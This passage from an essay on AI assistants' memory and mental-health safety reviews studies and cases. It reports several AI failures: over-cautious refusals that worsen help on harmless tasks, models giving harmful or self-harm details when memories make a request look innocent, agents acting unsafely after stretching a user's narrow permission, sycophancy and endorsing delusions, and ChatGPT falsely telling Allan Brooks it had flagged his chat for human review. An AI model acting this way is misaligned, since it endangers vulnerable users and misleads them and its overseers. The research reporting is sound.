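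In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, the extra information was relevant to the question. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of irrelevant information. The researchers gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding, which describes a situation and asks what the person in it most likely feels. In one question, Kevin receives an unexpected promotion, and the correct answer is joy. The researchers then put a profile of the user into the model's memory. The user is not Kevin, so the profile should not change the answer. They removed nine of the 42 questions because annotators thought the answers might reasonably depend on a person's background.

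With a user profile, performance changed significantly in 11 of the 15 models, and nearly all of those got worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.9% without a profile, 80.1% when the user was wealthy and well connected, and 77.4% when the user faced poverty or other barriers. Six models did significantly better with the advantaged profiles than with the disadvantaged ones, and one did significantly worse. For Claude, the drop in accuracy from adding either profile was much larger than the difference between the two.

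In a further experiment on advice, the models chose between possible responses to someone who was angry, sad, afraid or disgusted, and the team scored their choices against experts' rankings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse for women and non-binary users than for men, while one version of Qwen 3 4B did better. Because the direction of the difference varies between models, a company can't correct for it with a general rule and has to test its own system.

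The models tested are now old, and a multiple-choice test is very different from a conversation at night. But an assistant that misreads Ruth's fear as irritation because of her age or religion could give her the wrong kind of help, and she would have no way of knowing why. The team reduced the problem in two small models by training them on 500 examples of answers that ignored irrelevant details. In one model, the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.3 and reversed direction. Both models became slightly worse at following instructions.

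Together with Wu and colleagues' results, this is a reason to choose carefully what enters the model's context when someone is in distress. A safety plan and a recent crisis are relevant to what Ruth needs, but her income and religion usually aren't, unless she has said how they matter, for example that her minister is the person she would ring.

### What people want an assistant to remember

The people Purohit and Heuer interviewed wanted some memory, but wanted to control it. One said, "I like that it remembers, but I'd want to choose what it keeps". Others worried about privacy or becoming too dependent. Several wanted help that was easier to use in a bad moment, since long blocks of text can overwhelm someone with anxiety or ADHD. One participant suggested a daily check-in with set questions, and another hoped that ChatGPT could tell her therapist how she was feeling.

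Some also wanted the assistant to sound more like them. One 62-year-old woman asked for a female voice of about her own age. The results from Fang and colleagues suggest that a cautious way to offer this is to let her choose the voice in the settings, so that her age and gender need not influence how the model interprets her feelings.

One participant also observed that a therapist can come back to a subject when the time is right and that ChatGPT can't. Memory alone would not give ChatGPT that ability, and Min's team measured much the same weakness. The group of participants was small and excluded people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, who may want something different.

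### Two replies to Ruth

Suppose Ruth has shared her safety plan with the assistant, and tonight she writes, "I can't keep doing this." A good generic reply might be:

> That sounds exhausting. Are you having thoughts of suicide? If you might act on them, please call the emergency services now. You can also ring a crisis line at any hour. What has become too much? Is there anyone you trust who could be with you tonight?

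A reply that uses her plan might be:

> I'm sorry tonight is so hard. Are you having thoughts of suicide? If you might act on them, please call the emergency services now. Your plan starts with the radio in the kitchen, then ringing Leah. Could you do one of those? The crisis line on your plan is open too.

Both replies ask the direct question and tell her how to get urgent help, so the second is no less cautious than the first. But the second is easier for her to act on, because she doesn't have to think of someone to call or explain what has happened, and she chose the suggestions herself. It also leaves therapy and other long-term plans for later. It gives the crisis line last because she has said that being given a number straight away makes her feel brushed off.

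The second reply refers to the plan without mentioning the suicide attempt that led to it. Ruth shared the plan so that the assistant would use it on a night like this. Bringing up the attempt before she does would raise a separate question about privacy.

The plan could still be wrong for tonight. Ruth may have just argued with Leah, or the radio may have stopped helping weeks ago. An old plan can mislead an assistant much as an old label can, so the reply asks whether she could do one of these things instead of telling her to do it. If she says no, the assistant should drop the suggestion, ask who else she could contact, and offer to update the plan with her once she is calmer. If it can't find a plan at all, the generic reply is much safer than guessing what she might find comforting.

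The generic reply is the right place to start with Ines. If she says she is safe but worn out, the assistant can ask what has helped before and who knows how she is feeling. After two or three answers, it could be nearly as specific with her as with Ruth. When she is feeling better, it could suggest that she write a plan of her own, ideally with a professional, and ask whether she wants the assistant to keep a copy.

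## When familiarity weakens caution

Ruth's safety plan lets an assistant help her more precisely without being less careful. But memories can also make an assistant less careful, even if its developers never intended this. It can happen even when every memory is true and the user isn't trying to trick anybody.

### How a harmless memory excuses a harmful request

Intent legitimation starts when a user asks for something the assistant would refuse to give a stranger. The memory system retrieves a related but innocent fact about the user, such as a hobby, a job or a bereavement, which suggests an innocent reason for the request. The model then answers as though the user had given that reason, although the information is no less dangerous.

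*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes Audrey, a simulated user who enjoys hiking. The model refuses a harmful request when it has no memories of her, but with those memories it treats the same request as a question about campfires and gives detailed instructions. Nobody wrote the memories to deceive the model, so a filter that looks for malicious entries would not flag them.

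The model's reasoning has some basis, since a hiker is probably more likely than a stranger to have an innocent reason for asking. But a likely innocent reason may not be enough when a wrong guess could do serious harm.

Guo and colleagues built a test called PS-Bench to measure the problem. They gave ten simulated users long histories of everyday conversation, then sent harmful requests to five models, with and without memory. They used five memory systems, each retrieving three memories per request. An automatic judge counted a response as harmful if the model accepted the request and gave details somebody could act on. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses, with the range across the five memory systems.

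| Model | All requests, no memory | All requests, with memory | Self-harm requests, no memory | Self-harm requests, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5 | 24.5–29.3 | 5 | 11–17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1 | 26.8–29.7 | 16 | 17–22 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8 | 19.9–24.9 | 4 | 10–20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6 | 14.0–22.2 | 2 | 6–12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0 | 21.4–30.9 | 1 | 20–40 |

Harmful responses rose with every combination of model and memory system. The smallest relative increase was 15.8%, for GPT-4o-mini, which already gave the most harmful responses without memory. The largest was 243.7%, for DeepSeek-V3.2. Memory systems that store detailed episodes generally increased harmful responses more than Mem0, which stores more abstract notes and had the smallest increase in four of the five models.

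The subject of the memories mattered more than their number. Guo and colleagues added harmless conversations about one of five themes (irritability, depression, illness, money worries or loneliness) to some users' histories. Harmful responses from GPT-4o rose mainly when the theme matched the request, and stayed level or fell when it didn't. Hundreds of chats about recipes may therefore do little to weaken a refusal about self-harm, while a few about depression could weaken it considerably. This is a concern for Ruth, whose memories match the requests that call for the most care.

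The team also rewrote harmful requests to fit each user's life. Without memory, the rewritten requests were about as dangerous as the originals, but with memory they led to far more harmful responses. The increase was largest for Deborah, a simulated user who had lost close family and friends and relied heavily on the assistant for emotional support. It was small for Evan, who mostly discussed his daily routine.

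The amount of memory may still matter. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of office assistants and agents that use software tools, safety violations became more common as memory accumulated. Shuffling the order of past tasks didn't remove the effect. The two results are compatible because a longer history is more likely to contain something that matches a given request.

Guo and colleagues also tested a remedy. Before answering, the assistant checks whether any retrieved memory could make the request look legitimate. If one could, the assistant keeps the memories but adds a short reminder not to use personal information to justify or soften a dangerous request.

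With GPT-4o-mini, this remedy cut harmful responses by about 27% on average across three memory systems. For two of them, the rate fell from nearly 29% to just under 20%, lower than the model's rate without memory. So part of the benefit may come simply from reminding the model to be careful, and such a reminder could help with Ines too. The remedy hardly affected how well those two systems recalled ordinary facts, but the third system's recall score fell by nearly a fifth. GPT-4o-mini was also the model that memory had harmed least, so the result doesn't show that a reminder would solve DeepSeek's much larger problem with self-harm requests.

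### What newer models do

PS-Bench tested models from 2024 and 2025, using a single request in each test. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and found a related failure. It didn't test conversations about suicide, but its experiment closely resembles what might happen if Callum told an assistant to stop asking about suicide.

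In the experiment, a user gave the model a minor coding chore, such as deleting an out-of-date file. When the model asked for confirmation, the user said this wasn't necessary, and the model wrote a note for future use. In a new session, the model faced a simulated task with much higher stakes, in which it should check something or ask the user before acting. Without a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely less than 1% of the time. With a note, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely 66–81% of the time and Opus 4.7 35–58% of the time, depending on the type of task. Permission given for a coding chore also carried over to tasks in everyday life.

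The notes were usually broader than what the user had said. Of 599 notes, 93% gave wider permission than the original instruction. Liang and colleagues express the problem in terms of scope. Let *S*(*H*) be the situations in which the user's instruction really applies, and *S*(*m*) the situations that the stored note covers. The note is too broad if

*S*(*m*) ⊄ *S*(*H*)

which means that it covers at least one situation the instruction didn't. Suppose Callum writes, "You don't need to ask about suicide, this is only about my essay." An accurate note would apply to that essay. If the assistant stores "Doesn't want to be asked about suicide", the note also covers the night after a break-up.

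Better notes would help, but they wouldn't be enough. When Liang and colleagues gave the models the original conversation instead of a note, the two Claude models still acted unsafely in 10–60% of cases. The transcript showed exactly what the user had permitted, but the models generalised from it. Models also didn't consistently act more unsafely when a note looked broader, so a company can't establish that its assistant is safe just by reading the notes.

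Personal information can also make models more cautious. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) gave models harmful and harmless tasks with no information about the user, with a short description of an ordinary job and hobbies, or with that description plus "I have a mental health condition." The description generally reduced harmful behaviour, and the extra sentence often reduced it slightly further, though not all of these differences were statistically reliable.

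One possible reason for the contrast with PS-Bench is that an office job and a liking for films don't suggest an innocent reason for a harmful request. In PS-Bench, by contrast, the memory system searched for material related to the request. Adding a short text designed to stop the model refusing could also weaken or cancel the protection.

The extra caution affected harmless tasks too. GPT-5.2's average score on them fell from 62% with no description to 56% with one, and to 52% when the user also mentioned a mental health condition. Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 60% to 51% and then 45%. If Ruth's assistant behaved like this, her disclosure could make it worse at helping her with a spreadsheet, and she would be no safer.

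### How agreement builds up

An assistant can also become less careful through sycophancy, or agreeing with a user too readily. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied this with real chat histories in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 students in the United States used a chatbot for their ordinary questions, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice about ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. A response counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the person had done anything wrong.

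Without any history, Gemini 2.5 Pro was sycophantic in 30% of its responses and Claude Sonnet 4 in 36%. Adding a memory profile drawn from a student's chats raised those rates by an estimated 45 percentage points for Gemini and 33 for Claude. Adding the full conversations instead raised them by only 12 and 2 points. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the response, so the instruction may have contributed more to the increase than the memories did. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either the profile or the conversations, which suggests that developers can avoid the problem.

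Other tests of memory systems raise the same concern. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that three widely used systems may increase sycophancy. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether an assistant can ignore a retrieved memory, limit its influence or update it when appropriate. Besides retrieving the right memory, an assistant has to recognise when that memory shouldn't affect the answer.

A request for kindness can also have this effect. In a study by Liang and colleagues, simulated users described a painful event, such as losing a job or a pet, and asked for comfort instead of advice. The models' notes from those chats affected how they later judged the user's work. When told that the user had written the weaker of two poems, all five Claude models became 26 to 35 percentage points more likely to prefer it. Fable 5 missed reasoning errors in 24% of the user's flawed arguments, up from 19%.

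Memory doesn't always make a model more agreeable. Notes from users who had asked for tougher criticism made models find flaws in sound arguments. The more general failure is that a model treats what somebody needed once as a rule for every occasion. Ruth may want gentleness on a bad night, but that doesn't mean she wants the assistant to agree that her family would be better off without her.

### Delusions that nobody challenges

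Agreement is especially dangerous when a user is losing touch with reality. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani et al., 2026) simulated 4,200 conversations between distressed users and six models. In matched conversations, users showed the same pattern of distress with and without a delusion, such as believing that the AI was conscious or that they had a divine mission. Each conversation had 16 turns and ended with the user mentioning self-harm, suicide or harm to others.

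Some models became far less protective when the user was delusional. In the final, most dangerous phase, the small open-weight model OLMo-3-7B directed users towards help at least once in 66% of conversations without a delusion, but in only 22% of those with one. When the researchers told models to assess distress before replying, the models recognised it almost as often in delusional users as in others, so OLMo's lower rate was not due to a failure to notice distress.

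The difference was associated with accepting the user's premises. In delusional conversations, the longer a model had gone without challenging the belief, the less likely it was to direct the user to help (correlation −0.44). In the matched conversations without delusions, the correlation was slightly positive. Aquilina and colleagues suggest that each unchallenged premise adds to a "narrative debt", which makes it harder for the model to step outside the story when the user is in danger. This is a hypothesis, since they didn't vary the number of accepted premises directly.

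They also did not test long-term memory, which could carry the problem from one conversation to the next. If an assistant goes along with a user's claim to have made a historic discovery and stores it as a fact, the next conversation starts with the claim already accepted, so the user would no longer get a fresh opinion by starting a new chat.

The better models largely avoided the problem. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed delusions in fewer than 5% of turns, compared with 41–61% for the four open-weight models. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports a similar divide in another study, in which Grok and Gemini encouraged delusions while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model did not. Asking the weaker models to assess distress didn't stop them from endorsing delusions. Having them check for a delusion and then plan a suitable reply helped, but some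 were poor at recognising delusions.

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5% described the user or their ideas as having great significance. To continue the story in new conversations, some participants wrote elaborate messages carrying over "their" chatbot's personality and memory, in effect building a long-term memory by hand.

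Participants expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. These figures don't measure how common such failures are among ordinary users, because the researchers sought out people who had come to harm and left out logs without signs of delusion. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, which newer models have superseded.

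### Allan Brooks and Michael Lines

Allan Brooks had used ChatGPT for years, much like a search engine. Over three weeks in May 2025, he came to believe that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and that the world's future depended on him (Longreads, 2025). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, analysed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words. According to Futurism, he used classifiers that OpenAI had helped develop and had published, and found "unwavering agreement" in more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks.

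Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought memory might be making such cases worse. In DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, she points out that with memory across chats, "when you start a fresh chat, it's actually not fresh". The article adds that delusional chats seemed to become more common around the time OpenAI introduced the feature. This is weak evidence, because the models and the number of people using them were also changing, and we can't know how Brooks's three weeks would have gone with memory switched off.

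Brooks's case also shows what can go wrong when an assistant falsely claims to have involved other people. When he realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report it. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how ChatGPT repeatedly told him it had flagged the conversation for human review, which it could not do. When he wrote to OpenAI himself, the company's first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered. Somebody in danger who believes an assistant has already called for help might not call for it themselves.

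Brooks came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering him, but he carried on. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation. Its simulated user is perfectly rational, starts undecided between a true and a false belief, and updates by Bayes' rule after each reply. With probability π, the bot picks the reply that best supports the opinion the user has just expressed. Otherwise it reports a random piece of evidence.

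Over 100 rounds, users talking to an unbiased bot (π = 0) almost never became 99% sure of the false belief, but half of those talking to a bot that always flattered (π = 1) did. Even π = 0.1 significantly increased the risk. Restricting the bot to true statements reduced the risk but didn't remove it, because the bot could still choose which truths to mention. Warning users about flattery also helped only partly.

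Real people aren't ideal reasoners, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model still suggests that deleting an assistant's memory would not fully solve the problem, because the simulated bot needs only the user's latest opinion, and the user brings that opinion to every new conversation.

ChatGPT's stored information about Michael Lines may have included a strong reason for caution. Lines is suing OpenAI, and Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) gives his side of the case. It alleges that by autumn 2024 he had told ChatGPT about his bipolar disorder and medication, with memory switched on by default. In March 2025 he told it that he believed he was the "son of man", and that he worried this was "a crazy delusion". According to the complaint, ChatGPT described a possible "divine calling" and told him that doubt was part of the journey. He attempted suicide later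 that month and survived.

The complaint alleges that ChatGPT used what it had stored about Lines to keep him engaged, when the same information should have triggered safeguards. If so, the assistant became less cautious when it had reason to be more cautious. But the excerpts don't establish whether ChatGPT retrieved his diagnosis during the March conversations. It might have responded the same way to a stranger, in which case memory wasn't the main problem.

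Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* reports that there isn't enough research to tell whether AI creates a new kind of delusion or gives existing tendencies a new outlet. Either way, an assistant has reason not to endorse a delusion just because it has done so before.

### The case for loosening

The loosening of caution described so far has been accidental, but some users have good reasons to want it. A nurse on a night shift needs to know what dose of a drug is dangerous, and has told the assistant about her job many times. A writer whose brother died by suicide is working on a memoir, and the assistant puts a crisis number under every draft chapter. A man who has lived with depression for twenty years knows the warnings by heart and has asked the assistant to stop repeating them.

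Caution has drawbacks for all three. The nurse loses time and may turn to a worse source. The writer, who came for help with a difficult chapter, gets treated as a patient. The man with depression may stop mentioning his bad nights, and then the warnings can't protect him. Yildirim's results on harmless tasks suggest that needless caution is a real problem, and that it can affect people who disclose a mental health condition the most.

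Human professionals also relax with people they know. A hospital pharmacist who has worked with a nurse for years doesn't ask her to justify every question. An assistant's memories of a user are also evidence, since most people who have talked about nursing for months probably are nurses. An assistant that ignores this treats many honest people as suspects because a few others are dishonest.

But a memory that makes a request look innocent can also be a reason for concern. The nurse's job explains why she might ask about a dose, but doesn't show how she is feeling tonight. The writer's bereavement explains his subject, and he may be struggling with it. The third man's long illness explains why he is tired of warnings, but it also puts him at higher risk than the average user. Deborah's results in PS-Bench are troubling because the losses that made her vulnerable also seem to have made the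 model more willing to comply.

### A verified role and a remembered claim

One answer is to loosen safeguards for roles that somebody has checked, but not for claims that an assistant merely remembers. If a hospital gives its nurses an assistant through their work accounts, the hospital vouches for who they are, limits what the assistant is for, and can close an account when somebody leaves. The assistant can then answer a nurse's question about doses even on her first day, because her role justifies the answer regardless of how well the assistant knows her.

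A remembered claim offers much less assurance. The user may have been joking, may have changed jobs, or may share the account with somebody else. The system may also have garbled what they wrote, so that "my sister is a nurse" becomes "works in nursing". *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) examines how consolidating memories turns hearsay into confidently stated facts. In some *PersistBench* (2026) tests, a stored profile describes the user as an expert with a clearly mistaken opinion, and models commonly fail by deferring to that opinion. A false claim could therefore gain authority by staying in the record.

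Verifying a user's role works best for the nurse, but even for her it is incomplete. Student nurses, home carers and people looking after a sick parent may need the same information but have no employer to vouch for them. Checking their identity would mean giving an AI company more personal data. A verified role shows only that someone has a professional reason to ask such questions, so if the nurse writes that she can't go on, the assistant should respond as it would to anyone.

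Another objection is that assistants often believe what strangers tell them. If a stranger could get an answer by typing "I'm a nurse", it seems inconsistent to ignore months of evidence that another user is one. A reasonable reply is that a remembered claim should count for no more than the same claim made in the current message. When a nurse explains in one sentence why she needs to know the dose tonight, she connects her job to this request, and the assistant can ask a follow-up question. If that sentence would be enough for the assistant to give a stranger dangerous information, its rule for strangers is too weak, and ignoring memories won't fix it.

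Verification can't help the writer or the man with depression, because nobody certifies grief or weariness. But much of what they want doesn't require less protection. The assistant can discuss the brother's death frankly and edit the chapter without supplying details of methods, and it should do the same for a writer it has never met. If a crisis number under every draft does no good, the company should drop it for everyone. With the man who is tired of warnings, the assistant can keep its questions short and skip explanations he already knows, while still asking about suicide when a message gives it reason to.

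He may still find some of those questions unnecessary, and he may be right about most of them. PS-Bench measured whether models complied with harmful requests. It didn't test whether an assistant can safely repeat itself less to somebody who already knows the advice, so it is weak evidence against his request. A company could test this by randomly assigning half of a group of consenting long-term users to receive fewer repeated warnings, while keeping the direct questions and urgent help the same for both halves. The most useful outcome to measure would be whether the users who received fewer warnings became more willing to say when they were in danger.

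## Dependence on an assistant that remembers

Giving long-term users fewer repeated warnings might make them more willing to say when they are in danger. But if they tell only the assistant, nobody who could visit them or change their treatment will know. Memory could make users more likely to tell only the assistant, because confiding in an assistant that already has their history is easier than explaining it to a person who doesn't.

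### What counts as dependence

A user is dependent on an assistant when they find it hard to reduce their reliance on it and that reliance harms them or displaces other help. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) defines problematic AI use similarly, as use that a person has difficulty regulating and that interferes with other parts of their life.

Heavy use alone does not meet this definition. A translator may use an assistant for six hours a day and forget about it at weekends. Habit isn't enough either, because a daily word game can become a habit but rarely stops anyone from calling their family. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people spent 21 days either chatting daily with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. A review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), reports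 that the word games were more habit-forming at a follow-up four weeks later.

Trust is a belief about how good the help is, and people can depend on something they don't fully trust. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 adults in the United States who used general-purpose models for emotional support. Participants worried about dependency and about hearing only their own side, but many kept using the models anyway. Reliance is healthy when it helps the person and leaves their other sources of help intact.

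Suppose Ruth talks to the assistant for half an hour every night and Callum for only ten minutes, but Callum is dependent on it and Ruth isn't. Ruth tells her therapist the same things she tells the assistant, and when she went camping for a week without a signal, she missed it a little but managed. Callum used to talk to his flatmate and his mother about his worries, and now he tells neither of them. He once decided to stop using the assistant for a weekend and was back by Saturday lunchtime.

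Small changes would make both cases harder to judge. If Callum had never tried to stop, we would know only that the assistant had displaced other help. That is a good reason to ask him about it, but not proof of dependence. Ruth's therapist can help only with what Ruth tells her. If Ruth kept her Thursday appointments but told her worst thoughts only to the assistant, the assistant would have displaced much of the help the appointments were meant to provide.

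### How memory could make an assistant harder to leave

When Ruth is upset at midnight, the assistant already has a record of her suicide attempt, her sister and her GP. A new counsellor would need an hour to learn the same things. Each conversation with the assistant adds to that record, so a new counsellor would have more to catch up on.

Being remembered can also make people feel understood, which affects whom they turn to. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a study that assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal matters for three weeks with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to use none. People normally prefer advice from friends and family to advice from AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those assigned the flattering AI than among those assigned the neutral one. Feeling understood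 statistically accounted for 59% of the difference. The reported comparison concerns flattery, so it only indirectly supports the idea that memory would have the same effect.

A user who wants to leave also has to start again elsewhere. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that a classifier had labelled as likely to come from teenagers. Some users kept reminding a character of things it had forgotten, or copied old conversations into a new account. One user expected a character rebuilt on another service not to feel like the same companion. Letting users export their memories would therefore remove only part of the difficulty of leaving.

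The company can also take away what the user has come to rely on. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) describes a questionnaire on bonds with AI and includes, among the signs of emotional dependence, experiencing the deletion of an AI's memory as similar to a breakup. A change of model can have a similar effect even if the chat history survives. When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's standard menu, then restored it for paying users after an outcry.

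Some of that outcry came from people who had lost a work tool. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of posts protesting against GPT-4o's removal, 402 of 1,482 posts (27%) expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar. We can't infer from this how many ChatGPT users felt that way, since contented users had no reason to post. Some people were attached to how the model wrote, so preserving memory would not prevent every loss.

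### What researchers have assigned at random

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Participants talked to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day. The team randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study.

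These assignments made little difference to emotional dependence, which the team scored from 1 to 5 by asking people about distress at separation and feeling they needed the chatbot. For a given amount of use, people who used voice scored 0.07 to 0.11 points lower than people who used text, and people assigned personal topics scored 0.06 points lower than people who chose their own. These comparisons are not fully randomised, because the team adjusted for time spent, and people using voice chose to talk for longer.

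The trial's most worrying result is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, after accounting for their starting levels. This is only a correlation, because participants chose how much to talk beyond the minimum. Someone whose month was going badly might well have talked more, so the result does not show that longer use caused the harm. The trial also had no group without a chatbot for comparison.

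*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same trial, complicates the finding on personal topics. It examined whom participants preferred to talk to about personal issues. Among those assigned personal topics, preference for talking to a human fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those free to choose their topics, the changes were a 5.4% fall and a 9.5% rise, and among those assigned impersonal topics they were negligible.

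The group with personal topics had slightly lower dependence scores than the group with a free choice, but its preferences shifted further away from confiding in people. These results are compatible because a person can stop turning to friends without craving a chatbot. A company that measured only craving could easily miss Callum. The preferences were self-reported, though, and may not match what participants later did.

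Shi and colleagues want regulators to cap memory between sessions in emotionally supportive conversations, on the grounds that memory speeds up attachment. That is plausible, but the OpenAI and MIT trial did not vary memory, so it can't show whether a cap would help.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking. The most relationship-seeking version joked, expressed emotions and acted as though it was invested in the user, while the least was formal and impersonal.

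The researchers also randomly assigned people to emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without memory. The memory consisted of summaries of earlier conversations, which the model was told to use. The table compares the effects, in points on a 0–100 scale except in the last row.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking rather than relationship-avoiding | Emotional rather than political topics | Memory rather than none |
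|---|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 | +3.0 |
| How conscious it seemed | +11.0 | +5.4 | +4.5 |
| User's emotional health after four weeks | No clear difference | Slightly worse | No clear difference |

Relationship-seeking models also made people sadder when each week's conversations ended, by 6.0 points. Their lead in how engaging people found them fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues regard wanting something more while liking it less as an early sign of dependence, and 23% of participants showed that pattern. About one more person showed it for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The classification counted even small changes, so these people were not necessarily dependent in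 the sense used here.

Memory improved a few measures of the relationship but mostly made no difference, even though people noticed it. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, those with memory gave an average of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for those without. Even without memory, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 13.2 points more personalised, so warmth can create some of the impression of being known.

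This is the best evidence against blaming memory for dependence, but it is incomplete. After four weeks of short conversations, the AI had far less to remember than an assistant that someone has used for a year. The participants also hadn't chosen the AI and had no reason to move to another one, so the trial could hardly test how hard it is to start again. For now, the evidence is stronger for limiting relationship-seeking behaviour, such as telling Ruth that the assistant missed her, than for limiting the memory that lets it use her safety plan.

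### What happens when people stop, and after a year

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States from using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group, roughly a move from the 50th percentile to the 46th, and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the study, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 who answered a follow-up survey.

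Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally ask an AI. These small exchanges may matter more than they seem. But going without AI did not significantly change participants' mood or wider wellbeing. The trial also included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded many of the most dependent users.

The benefit was greater for people with older accounts, while daily time spent made no difference. Memory could explain this, since older accounts tend to hold more history, but Zhao and colleagues didn't assign account age, and early users may differ from later ones in many other ways. Long use could also make an assistant part of a person's routine even if it had no memory.

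Studies lasting a year or so are correlational. Suh and colleagues surveyed 114 adults a year after a five-week experiment in which people used AI for social and emotional purposes, which had found no increase in dependence. In the survey, problematic use was more common among people who had earlier reported stronger motives of any kind for using AI, including practical ones. The purposes they used it for, especially emotional ones, explained more of this link than how often they used it. However, the researchers measured problematic use only at the end, so some participants' use may already have been problematic when they described their motives.

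Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who used it intensively at first tended to continue, and those who did reported slightly lower wellbeing. Less time with other people in person accounted for most of the link. But the team measured that time in the same survey as current chatbot use, so loneliness could have come before the intensive use. Character.AI users may also differ from people who mostly want help with practical tasks such as spreadsheets.

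Neither study varied how much the assistant remembered. But they suggest that a company looking for early signs of dependence should pay attention to what people use an assistant for and whom they still talk to, as well as how many hours they spend on it.

### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, and that by Thanksgiving she had used the word depression. They did not know how much danger she was in. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, says neither Sophie's closest friend nor her therapist knew.

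Months later, that friend looked through Rottenberg's laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversations with Harry, a therapist persona Rottenberg had set up in ChatGPT. Her family had supported her throughout. Her parents had taken her in and helped her find a local therapist, according to an NPR broadcast carried by Connecticut Public (2026).

This does not show that ChatGPT caused her death. Many people with suicidal thoughts tell nobody, and she might have hidden hers from her therapist even without chatbots. Writing to Harry may have helped on some nights. Reiley believes that ChatGPT stopped her daughter from opening up to other people, and she may be right, but we can't know what Rottenberg would have done without it. It is also unclear how much memory contributed, since a person can return to a persona or keep a long conversation going without a memory feature.

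The case does show that a patient's therapist may not have the information that matters most. ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line to Rottenberg, and nobody knows whether she called. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that someone who intends to die by suicide needs to reach a person trained to assess the risk and get them into care. An assistant that only suggests a helpline leaves the user to make that contact alone, when they may be least able to do so.

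If Ruth tells an assistant something she has kept from her therapist, it should say plainly that the therapist needs to know. It could offer to help her write two or three sentences to send before Thursday. Memory would let it ask whether she sent them the next time she brings the subject up. The assistant can do all this and still listen to her. If she is in immediate danger, it should focus on getting her help straight away.

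### How therapy ends

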